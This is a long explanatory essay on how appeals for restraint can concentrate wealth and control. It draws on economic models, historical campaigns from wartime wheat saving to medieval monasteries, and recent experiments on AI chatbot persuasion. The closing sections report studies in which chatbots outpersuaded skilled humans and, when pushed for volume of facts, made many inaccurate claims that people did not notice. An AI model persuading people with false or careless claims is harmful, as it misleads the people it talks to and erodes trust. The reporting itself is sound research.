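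Suppose each of the ten people now lives on capital of 100 that returns a constant 10% a year after wear and tear. The nine spend half their income and reinvest the rest, while the persuader spends all of hers. After fifty years each of the nine owns about 1,150 and she still owns 100, so her share of the total has dropped from 10% to about 1%.

If the nine instead give her the unspent half every year, and she keeps living on 10 and invests the rest, then after fifty years they still own 100 each and she owns about 52,000, or 98% of the total.

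On these assumptions, a person who wants to control a large share of the world in the long run should encourage her rivals to spend more and save less. Trammell and Patel suggest a law that would have much the same effect. It would set a minimum rate of spending, to stop the heaviest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's.

The persuader could instead ask for the money later. After fifty years of saving, any one of the nine could make her more than twelve times richer by leaving her everything. So the savings argument is strongest against a persuader whose influence fades. If her followers are still devoted to her decades later, she may do better by letting them save than by asking for small gifts at the start. But she would depend on their devotion, and their heirs', the whole time.

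### Replies to Trammell and Patel

The fifty-year calculation depends heavily on the return never falling. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that this is an extreme assumption. He sees two ways for labour's share of income to fall to nothing. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital grows without limit, which requires that

return on an extra unit of capital > depreciation + impatience

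however much capital already exists. If the return ever drops below that level, people stop adding to the stock of capital. And rapid progress in AI raises depreciation, because this year's chips make last year's less valuable. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a further 3% for waiting, the next machine has to return more than 33%, for ever. Albrecht thinks the share of income going to capital might rise to 70% or 80% and then stop.

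This seems a good objection to the claim that owners will eventually get everything. It is less helpful to a persuader whose followers keep their savings, because her followers would still get richer than she does if she spends all her income, though more slowly and perhaps only up to a limit. Albrecht's version does preserve the chance to recover, since people who still earn wages can start saving again after they have spent everything.

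Imas doubts that the rich will want to keep accumulating wealth. On Patel's podcast, he argued that people mostly build fortunes to enjoy them and to be admired, and that the great industrialists ended up buying things and building libraries. He added that if people have enough of what machines can make, returns will fall and saving will become less attractive. He also expects people to keep paying for services they value partly because a person provides them. In one of his experiments, people valued an art print more when a person had made it than when an AI had. They valued the human-made print much less if there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect how much they valued the AI print.

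If Imas is right, some of the owners' wealth would flow back to workers as wages. But art prints are weak evidence about how people would spend a vast fortune, and Imas says economists lack the data to predict this. Trammell replied that a Mongolian herder centuries ago might have expected people with better machines to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented many more things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending.

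Trammell also pointed out that some people already keep accumulating wealth long after their needs are met. In the past, he said, their fortunes dispersed because their children squandered them or foundations spent them. Fortunes might stop dispersing if people lived much longer or could place tighter limits on what their heirs do with the money. Imas agreed that someone who wants wealth for its own sake would behave as Trammell and Patel predict, but he thinks such people are unusual. He had no reply to their suggestion that a few such people might be enough.

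People may keep accumulating money to gain influence, not only because they love money. Trammell mentioned the desire for political, philosophical or religious influence, and said that people get into "an arms race over what society looks like and what people believe." This seriously challenges the view that the rich will eventually have enough. A person can have enough of a consumer good such as yogurt, but someone who wants her creed to win needs more money whenever a rival raises more. In such a contest, gifts pay for appeals that bring in more gifts. How well counter-persuasion works determines whether the winner ends up with much power or the two sides mostly cancel out.

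In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, technology analyst Ben Thompson questions why ownership would matter so much in a world of plenty. He argues that if machines can do every job, everyone could have all the goods and services they want without owning any robots. Like Imas, he expects people to keep valuing one another's work, not least because they want to impress each other. He also finds it odd to suppose that AI would become that capable while the property laws of 2025 stayed in place.

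Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *Dos Capital* that he would not mind other people owning galaxies if he had plenty himself. This argument is most persuasive for food and clothing and less so for influence, and Mowshowitz accepts that enough wealth soon becomes power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who lists tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying up the news media as ways to turn wealth into power.

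Thompson has a more basic doubt about property. Hume observed that a right to property is an opinion people hold, and that government depends on this opinion. Savers keep their fortunes only as long as others respect their claims or someone enforces them. A leader who had taught her followers to save could try to convince everybody else that such fortunes were illegitimate. She would then be seeking the money through politics, and the savers would have plenty of money to resist her with. Mowshowitz doubts that human owners would keep control of capital at all once AI systems were making the decisions.

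### When restraint concentrates control

The most dependable way to turn followers' restraint into control is to have them give their unspent money to an organisation that a few people run and that spends it slowly. Donors, unlike lenders, have no claim to repayment. The leader doesn't have to live any better herself, and a religious order whose members vow poverty can become rich this way. Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, foundations and charitable trusts that commit to spending slowly will own a growing share of wealth. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning several times as much.

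If the followers keep their money, several more conditions must hold for the persuader to benefit. The supply of the good must be hard to increase, and the persuader must buy a lot of it, with few other buyers to share the benefit. The followers must also not return to the market with their savings a few years later. They are less likely to return if they really want less than if they are just waiting to buy.

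She must also ignore her own advice to benefit. If all ten people spend 5, the price falls to 0.50 and everyone gets 10 units, as before. Her gain in the original example came entirely from spending more than she asked the others to spend.

That difference also helps separate restraint for a public good from restraint for a private gain. Suppose the lake can replace only 50 fish a year. If all ten people take 5 each, the stock lasts, and the persuader benefits no more than anyone else. An electricity company that sends households reports on their energy use may be doing something similar, if lower demand prevents a blackout. But if the persuader takes 50 fish while the other nine take 5 each, she is using their restraint for herself, even if what she told them about the lake was true.

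Charity is harder to classify. The nine might give her their 45 units to feed people in a famine elsewhere, and she might send all of them and eat no more than before. Even if the purpose is public and the donors have every reason to trust her, she still decides who gets the food, so La Boétie's warning about rewarding good protectors with special powers applies to her too. If she had instead asked people to leave water in a reservoir during a drought, she would not decide who got the water unless she also controlled the dam. Whether she has wronged her followers by persuading them to want less is a separate question, about autonomy.

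## How far appeals have reduced consumption in practice

Governments, electricity companies and religious orders have asked people to consume less, and some left good records of the results. Appeals to the general public have mostly cut consumption by a few per cent. Bigger cuts usually came when prices, rules or shortages also pushed consumption down. Religious orders obtained far greater restraint from a much smaller number of people.

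### Wheatless days in America

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its allies badly needed American wheat, and that year's harvest was poor. Herbert Hoover, who ran the new US Food Administration, wanted to avoid rationing. He asked Americans to keep wheatless and meatless days, waste nothing, and replace the foods the armies needed with others. Sunday Magazine's *One Year of Hoover's Control* quotes a May 1918 article on the most urgent of these appeals. The harvest had left only about 20 million bushels beyond normal American needs, and nearly all of that was gone by Christmas. In January the British asked for 75 million more. According to the article, Americans saved 50 million bushels from their normal consumption, and the wheat went to Europe.

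In *The Relative Contribution of the Staple Commodities to the National Food Consumption*, the biologist Raymond Pearl (1919) measured what the whole country ate by adding imports to production, then subtracting exports, losses, animal feed and industrial uses. Wheat consumption in 1917–18 was 10.8% below the average of the previous six years, although the population was 5.7% larger. Pearl added the two figures and called the sum, 16.5%, the true conservation. Dividing relative consumption by relative population (0.892 ÷ 1.057) is more accurate and gives a fall of about 15.6% per person.

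This was a large change in a single year, but Americans mostly replaced the wheat with other grains. They ate about a fifth more corn and more than twice as much rye. The extra grain added more energy to the national diet than the missing wheat had supplied. Total food energy rose by 5.3%, while food energy per person fell by only 0.4%.

Many accounts nevertheless give a much higher figure for food in general. Shafer (2014) writes in *Rationing (USA)* that domestic consumption fell by about 15%. Pearl's data do not support that figure for food as a whole, but it is close to the fall in wheat consumption per person, so writers may have confused the two.

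It is also unclear how much of the fall in wheat consumption was voluntary. Pearl credited the Food Administration's recommendations and regulations together. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been the agency's chief statistician and dedicated *The Nation's Food* (1920) to Hoover. His method also cannot distinguish families that gave up bread from those that could not find or afford any. If foreign buyers take more of a poor harvest, people at home have to eat less of it, whether or not they respond to patriotic appeals.

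Americans were under other pressures too. The government fixed prices, and the National Archives' *In Freedom's Name* mentions a licensing system for restaurants and businesses. Shafer describes people watching their neighbours for breaches of the food rules, then shaming them in public or reporting them to the authorities. Someone who skips bread for fear of that is responding to something close to coercion. Shafer also reports that most scholars attribute the extra food America sent abroad mainly to farmers, who grew more because prices were high.

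Britain also began the war with a voluntary campaign to economise on food. Many people sympathised with it but hesitated to change their diets, and the government eventually resorted to compulsory rationing. Americans had an easier task because they had plenty of corn to turn to.

Hoover gained a reputation, though he kept none of the wheat. Farmers were paid for it, and soldiers and Europeans ate it. Schumm, in a popular history of rationing, notes that Hoover's relief work in Europe after the war earned him the nickname "Great Humanitarian", and in 1928 he won the presidency. The food campaign was only one reason for his rise, but a persuader can evidently benefit from other people's restraint without taking the goods they give up.

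### Kate Smith's eighteen hours

On 21 September 1943, the singer Kate Smith repeatedly appealed to CBS radio listeners to buy war bonds, from eight in the morning until two the next morning. Adatto (2011), in *Saving for Democracy*, credits her with raising $39 million that day. War bonds were loans to the government, so people who bought them had less money to spend on clothes or restaurant meals. The Treasury wanted the bonds to hold down inflation as well as pay for the war.

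The sociologist Robert Merton led a study of the broadcast, which he published as *Mass Persuasion* (1946). His team interviewed 100 people, 88 of them women, about Smith and her appeal. Merton concluded that much of her influence came from feelings listeners already had about her. His interviewees thought that advertisers, salesmen and politicians were constantly manipulating them. He called the salesman's false friendliness "pseudo-Gemeinschaft", or sham community. Smith seemed to be the exception because she appeared to live by what she preached, and listeners took her conduct as proof that she meant it. One admirer said she would feel terrible if Smith turned out to be a liar.

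If Merton was right, widespread distrust of manipulation can help a persuader who seems sincere. It would also mean that Smith used, in one day, trust that had taken her years to build. But people often don't know why they did something, and Merton didn't compare her listeners with similar people who had missed the broadcast. So the interviews are better evidence of what her admirers felt than of how many bonds she caused them to buy.

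The $39 million is also hard to interpret. Time reported that the radio industry knew of too many unfulfilled bond pledges, and that organisers planned a more impersonal approach for a later drive. Some buyers who did pay would have bought a bond that month anyway, or paid from savings and went on spending as before. Even at face value, Smith's total is about 0.02% of the $185.7 billion in war bonds that Adatto says Americans bought between 1941 and 1945.

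Personal requests seem to have worked better than publicity. In surveys from the drive in which Smith took part, almost half of those asked directly to buy bonds did so, compared with 17% of those who were not asked. Only 2% of farmers bought because of general promotion, but more than half bought when someone asked them. These comparisons were not randomised. Volunteers may have called first on the households most likely to say yes, and many people bought through savings plans at work, where refusing a colleague could be awkward. Still, the gap is large enough that asking probably made a difference.

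The money was a loan, so the Treasury controlled it only temporarily. History Matters' *This Is No Time for You to Take a Rest* puts the interest at 1.8%. Adatto writes that people's accumulated savings helped fuel a boom in consumption after the war.

### Why Keynes did not trust voluntary saving

Three years before Smith's broadcast, Keynes had argued that Britain could not rely on voluntary saving. In *How to Pay for the War* (1940), he pointed out that war work raises people's earnings while leaving less for them to buy. Suppose workers earn 100 and the shops have 80 units of goods to sell, because the rest of what the country makes goes to the army. The price per unit can stay at 1 only if the workers save 20. If appeals persuade them to save 5, they spend 95 and the price rises to 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19.

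The workers still get only 80 units. The missing 15 becomes extra profit for the sellers, who pay much of it in tax and lend much of the rest to the government. The government therefore gets the money for the war either way, and the national accounts will show enough saving even if the appeals have largely failed, because inflation has cut the workers' consumption instead. The workers have gone without just as much as if they had heeded the appeals, but the sellers end up holding most of the bonds.

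A single worker who saves more has almost no effect on prices, and other shoppers buy the goods she leaves. Keynes therefore proposed "deferred pay", a compulsory loan that the state would deduct from earnings and repay after the war. Britain adopted a smaller version in 1941.

Keynes's argument is a good reason not to treat America's enormous bond sales as a measure of persuasion. The United States used controls to limit price rises, and it rationed petrol, sugar, meat and coffee. Factories that had made cars and refrigerators were making tanks. Families had more money than they could easily spend, so lending it to the government meant giving up less comfort than it would have in peacetime. Schumm writes that after Pearl Harbor it soon became apparent that voluntary conservation would not be enough this time.

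### Trials with household electricity

Randomised trials are much better at separating the effect of an appeal from that of prices, news or the weather. The largest ones tested reports that a company called Opower mailed to households, comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours. The economist Hunt Allcott analysed trials covering about 600,000 American households in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) and found that the reports cut electricity use by an average of 2%.

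Scientific American's *Finding the "Weapons" of Persuasion to Save Energy* gives similar figures. Thirty utilities had cut energy use by at least 1.5%, and some regions had reached 3.5%. The article also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers hung signs on doors in a San Diego suburb every week for a month. Some signs appealed to the environment, to future generations or to the household's budget. Others truthfully said that most of the neighbours were already saving energy. Meter readings showed that only the message about the neighbours had reduced energy use.

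The account comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was Opower's chief scientist and so had a stake in the method. He also said that households that learned they were using less than their neighbours tended to use more, until the company put a smiling face next to their score. Allcott did not find that such signs of approval made the reports more effective. In later work covering 111 trials, he found that the first ten had overstated the programme's effect, because the places that adopted it early were unusually responsive. A persuader who tests an appeal on a receptive audience should likewise expect a smaller effect when extending it to everybody.

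The effect lasted fairly well. Allcott and the behavioural scientist Todd Rogers found that households cut back when a report arrived, then drifted towards their old habits until the next one. After about two years of reports, the new habits had become firmer. When the reports stopped, the remaining effect faded by only about 10% to 20% a year.

Other appeals have produced larger cuts, at least briefly. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Energy Conservation* summarises a study by Omar Asensio and Magali Delmas in which 118 households in a Los Angeles housing complex received messages about either the money they could save or the health effects of pollution from power generation. The money message cut energy use by nearly 16% at first, but almost none of that reduction remained after 100 days. The health message cut it by almost 22% at first, and a reduction of 8% to 10% remained.

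Asensio and Delmas suspected that the money message's effect faded partly because the savings were so small, typically about $79 a year. The health result offers some support for persuading people with moral reasons, but it comes from only 118 households over 100 days. The San Diego signs about the environment and future generations, which also gave unselfish reasons, had no effect. Some residents of the Los Angeles complex tried to use less electricity but used more because they misread the dials on their refrigerators.

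Higher prices reduced electricity use more than a moral appeal did in a direct comparison. Koichiro Ito, Takanori Ida and Makoto Tanaka (2018) asked one group of Japanese households to save electricity at times of peak demand, and charged another group much higher prices at those times. The request cut use by about 8% at first. Its effect shrank with repetition but recovered after a long enough pause. The higher prices cut use by about 14% to 17%, and their effect faded much less with repetition.

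Qatar is a harder test for persuasion, because its citizens pay nothing for electricity in their main home. For *The Power to Conserve* (2023), Al-Ubaydli, Cassidy and colleagues worked with the national utility to text customers in Doha twice a month from May to October 2019. One version of the message quoted a verse of the Qur'an against waste. The other reminded people that saving energy was a national priority with the Amir's support. Neither included tips or the customer's usage.

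In the researchers' preferred sample, customers assigned to receive messages used 3.2% less electricity than the control group. The researchers estimated that the messages reduced use by 3.8%, or about 106 kilowatt-hours a month, among customers whose phones received one. The religious and national messages worked about equally well.

These estimates are fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 3.2% runs from almost nothing to about 6%. The preferred sample also leaves out many of the original customers because of problems with the electricity data. With the larger sample, the estimate is 2.6% and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had too few readings after the messages stopped to judge whether people kept saving electricity.

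It is clearer who gained from the restraint in Qatar than in the American trials. An American household that uses less electricity has a lower bill, whereas a Qatari citizen who turns down the air conditioning saves money for the state, which had been reluctant to start charging citizens for electricity. Energy subsidies cost the state about $6.8 billion a year, or 3.6% of the country's output. Even a 3% cut is worth having for a persuader who already pays for what everyone else uses. Qatari citizens living in villas used nearly 17 times as much electricity as the average American household, so they could also give up a lot without much discomfort.

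### Cape Town's drought

Cape Town cut its water use by more than half, from about 1.2 billion litres a day in February 2015 to a little over 500 million in early 2018. After three dry years, the city had warned that it might have to turn off most household taps on a date it called Day Zero. Residents would then have had to queue for a daily ration, but rain arrived before the taps had to close.

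Measures other than persuasion also did much to reduce water use in Cape Town. The city raised its water tariffs steeply, restricted the watering of gardens and lowered the pressure in its pipes. It fitted heavy users' supplies with devices that limited how much water they could draw. From February 2018 it told everyone to use no more than 50 litres a day. A few weeks earlier the mayor, Patricia de Lille, had said that the city could no longer just ask people to stop wasting water and had to force them.

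Kerri Brick, Samantha De Martino and Martine Visser estimated the effect of some of the appeals alone in a randomised trial with about 400,000 Cape Town households during the drought. Adding various messages to household bills cut water use by between 0.6% and 1.3%. This probably understates persuasion's whole contribution, because the control group heard the same news, saw the same posters and talked to the same neighbours. The Day Zero announcement may well have frightened people into saving far more water than the bill messages did. But the tariffs and restrictions also applied to both groups, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of the remaining reduction came from persuasion.

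As with American wheat, some of the apparent restraint was substitution. Wealthier residents drilled boreholes and watered their gardens with groundwater, which did not count towards the city's total. The saved water stayed in dams that everybody relied on, and officials decided how to share it out. The officials gained a reserve for the city but little for themselves. The city government lost revenue because it sold less water, which was one reason charges rose.

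### Poor monks and rich monasteries

Monks and nuns have given up much more than any of these households. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, which governed much of Western monastic life, forbade a monk to own anything, even a book or a pen. A newcomer had to give his property to the poor or to the monastery before he joined. He then worked for the community, which fed him simply. Monks made this commitment for life, and the institutions survived for centuries.

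Few people accepted such terms. About one person in 200 in England was a monk, nun or friar in the 1530s, or roughly 12,000 out of a population of 2.5 million. Not all monks and nuns had been persuaded to choose poverty. In the early Middle Ages, parents could hand over young children to a monastery, and monasteries offered many adults safer food and shelter than life outside. The daily routine, their superiors and the lack of property to return to then made leaving difficult. Monastic poverty is therefore evidence that lasting restraint is possible, but it doesn't show that words alone can sustain it.

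Most of the monasteries' wealth came from people who had taken no vow. Landowners gave them estates, often in return for prayers for the souls of the donor and his family. The prayers were valuable only to people who accepted what the Church taught about the afterlife, so even this apparent exchange depended on persuasion, which had created demand for something the monasteries could supply at very little cost. Donors who left land at death gave up no consumption of their own, but their heirs had to live on less.

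The amounts were large. The historian David Knowles estimated that monasteries received about a sixth of the income from land recorded in Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085. For continental Europe, David Herlihy estimated the Church's total holdings from medieval deeds, which described a plot of land by naming the owners on each side. The share of these neighbours that were churches or monasteries is a rough guide to the share of land they held. By that measure, the Church's share grew from about a tenth in the early eighth century to about a third in the ninth, though it later fell. The surviving deeds came largely from church archives, which could bias the figure upwards.

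A monastery had an advantage over any family because it never died. Under feudal law, a lord collected a payment when an heir took over a tenant's land, managed the estate if the heir was a child, and got the land back if the tenant had no heirs or committed a serious crime. None of this happened with abbey land. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". Church rules also discouraged abbots from selling, so abbeys tended to gain land and keep it. The monasteries come close to the organisation described earlier, which collects its followers' savings and spends them slowly.

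Kings eventually tried to stop gifts of land to monasteries. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain (1279) banned transfers of land to religious houses and let the lord seize anything transferred in breach of it. The crown soon began to license exceptions, increasingly for a fee, so the statute became more a way to control and tax gifts than a complete ban. Monasteries also kept the land they already had.

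Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their property. The abbots had controlled great wealth for centuries, far longer than most persuaders could hope to, but they could not defend it against a king with soldiers, a compliant parliament and a rival account of what the Church was for. Their fate supports both Hume's view that property depends on opinion and the simpler view that it depends on force.

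### What chatbots have been shown to change

In principle, a chatbot could make direct requests, like those that sold war bonds, at the low cost of an Opower letter. Researchers have begun to study AI appeals for restraint, but so far the evidence covers what people, or simulated people, say they will do.

*OceanChat* (2025) tested AI characters (a beluga whale, a jellyfish and a seahorse) that talked with people about protecting the sea. Of the 900 participants, some talked with a character, some read a story in which the character spoke but could not reply, and the rest read ordinary scientific information. Talking with a character increased people's stated intention to act and their preference for sustainable choices more than reading did.

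People's sustainable consumption scores beforehand were by far the best predictor of their scores afterwards, with a coefficient of 0.93. Participants who found the talking whale more humanlike scored slightly higher (0.04), but that might just reflect existing differences between them and the other participants. The researchers took both measurements within a short period, leaving participants hardly any time to change their shopping. The experiment is therefore evidence about intentions, not about how much people later bought or ate.

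*Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) is even further removed from what people actually eat, because language models played both the persuader and the meat eater. The simulated meat eaters then filled in psychological questionnaires. The results resembled those of earlier studies with people, so simulation may be a cheap way to pick out promising arguments before testing them on people.

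Neither study shows how much people would cut back. The Qatar trial would be easy to repeat with a chatbot instead of text messages, because electricity meters record how much people actually use, regardless of what they report.

Such a trial could also help explain why personal requests sold so many more bonds than the radio did. A chatbot might do nearly as well as a volunteer if people responded because somebody had spoken to them directly and answered their doubts, but probably not if they responded because the volunteer was a neighbour or workmate they would have to face the next day.

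## How well AI systems persuade compared with skilled people

In text conversations, recent AI models have shifted people's political opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did, and have persuaded people to give more to charity. The AI models shifted opinions by a few percentage points more on average, and most of the change in opinion fades within a year. AI's advantage is fairly new, since experiments up to early 2025 mostly found AI and people about equally persuasive.

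### Early experiments found a tie

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Huang and Wang, which covered 121 experiments with about 54,000 people. AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. The analysis dates from 2023, so most of the AI it covered was much cruder than today's chatbots.

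*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared people directly with large language models, the only type of AI it considers and the technology behind chatbots. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

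Results differed a lot between studies, though. Compared with people, AI seemed to do better in a conversation than in a single message. Hölbling and colleagues had only 12 comparisons, and they warn that their statistical model may fit those 12 too closely to apply to others. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025.

### Chatbots in three elections

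Two much larger studies appeared in December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes the one in *Nature*, in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before three national elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

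Rand told AFP, in a report that Vanguard published, that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland also changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. Nobody checked how these people actually voted.

The smaller American effect may mean chatbots have less effect on people who have already made up their minds. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the computational social scientist Lisa Argyle points out that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose.

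### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The other December study, published in *Science*, investigated what makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues.

In the British experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. Earlier in 2025, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly better than a generic message. The British result on interaction seems more convincing because those experiments were much larger. The two studies roughly agree on tailoring, since giving the models information about the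 person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points in the British experiments.

Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Changes developers make after that initial training can matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

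Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

The most effective instruction was to give people facts. Opinions moved by 8.3 points on average when the researchers told models only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 when they told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some subtler techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instruction could move opinions by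 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had started out disagreeing.

### Debaters, canvassers and a £1,000 prize

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who are good at persuading, which neither December study did. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three were about opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth was about donations to charity. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes.

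The researchers tried hard to give the human side a good chance. Besides ordinary survey participants, they recruited the winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people and involved 9,475 conversations. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions themselves, had three weeks' notice and averaged eight hours of paid research. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

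The best persuaders among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could each win prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned about £8 extra per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
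| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary participants, so skill clearly helped. But AI moved opinions by about 13 points and led on all ten policy questions. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. More than half of the opponents still did not change sides, so the AI was superhuman only in the modest sense that it beat skilled people on average.

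Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people. The best, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, because a person can do well in a few conversations by luck, so it might understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (some debaters took part twice) were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

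These estimates also show little sign of exceptional human persuaders in short text chats with strangers. Within each group, people differed little in underlying ability, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points overall. But a computer assigned the debaters' partners, so the study would have missed the talent that Lyndon Johnson seems to have had, which depended on knowing his colleagues and choosing whom to approach.

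Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had gone well, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the experiment before coaching and by 4.1 points in the one after it.

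### Why the AI won

To test whether the AI won because it wrote much faster and at greater length, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' speed and had them write messages about as long as the debaters'. These models' effect fell by 4.2 points, and they only tied with the coached debaters.

The slowed AI also made far fewer claims that someone could check, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues think that this is the main reason for AI's lead. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions. The relationship was roughly

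effect on opinion ≈ a + b × log(number of claims)

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of the number of claims therefore goes with about the same gain, and going from 40 claims to 41 adds much less than going from 4 to 5.

Other evidence supports this account. In the *Nature* study, according to Waldron, chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. People who talked with the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale than those who talked with the normal AI, and said they had learned correspondingly less. They rated how well it understood them only about 7 points lower.

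The number of claims doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Coaching gave the debaters 1.6 extra claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12. If going from 12 claims to 37 is worth 4.2 points, the formula implies that going from 4.6 to 12 is worth about 3.6, so the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters, but they tied. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or people responded to something else about them. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant. With the slowed AI included, the remaining difference was 1.4 points in the humans' favour.

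The study's rules may also have contributed to the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and the persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could deliver facts much faster than the debaters did, which might reduce the AI's lead if persuasion depends on the volume of facts.

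### Arguing back

People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a person and others with a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking with AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it could not really hold an opinion or had a fixed one. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI.

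Slowing the AI down also made it seem more human, by 7.5 points on the participants' ratings. If people therefore argued with it more, part of its lost effect might have come from their resistance rather than from the missing facts. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The evidence on whether people's beliefs about the persuader matter is mixed. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no substantial difference in persuasiveness when Americans knew that AI had written a message. A reader can't argue with a written message, so this does not directly contradict Tomaino. But Rand and Pennycook's group also found that chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking with a human expert. Much of the effect evidently comes from the arguments themselves.

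Suspicion of bias made more of a difference. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Its corrections were 28% less persuasive when people had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party.

### False claims worked about as well as true ones

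A persuader who wins by making many claims has a reason to be careless about their accuracy. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to fact-check more than 466,000 claims, and validated this method against professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, however, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The combination of model, training and instruction that moved opinions most made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

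Rand's explanation, in Science News, is that a chatbot that has to give many facts will "run out of good ones" and start using worse ones. If he is right, the falsehoods are a by-product and don't themselves make the chatbot more persuasive. One test gives this weak support. When the researchers told a large model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to give facts. The support is weak because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

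The expert study's findings about the audience are more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes in opinion. People were also very poor at noticing false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones.

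Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but accuracy varied widely between models and also varied with the cause they argued for. In all three countries in the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told the model to be fact-based, according to Nature Asia. Rand told AFP that the models were probably reflecting patterns in their training text.

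### Donations and signatures

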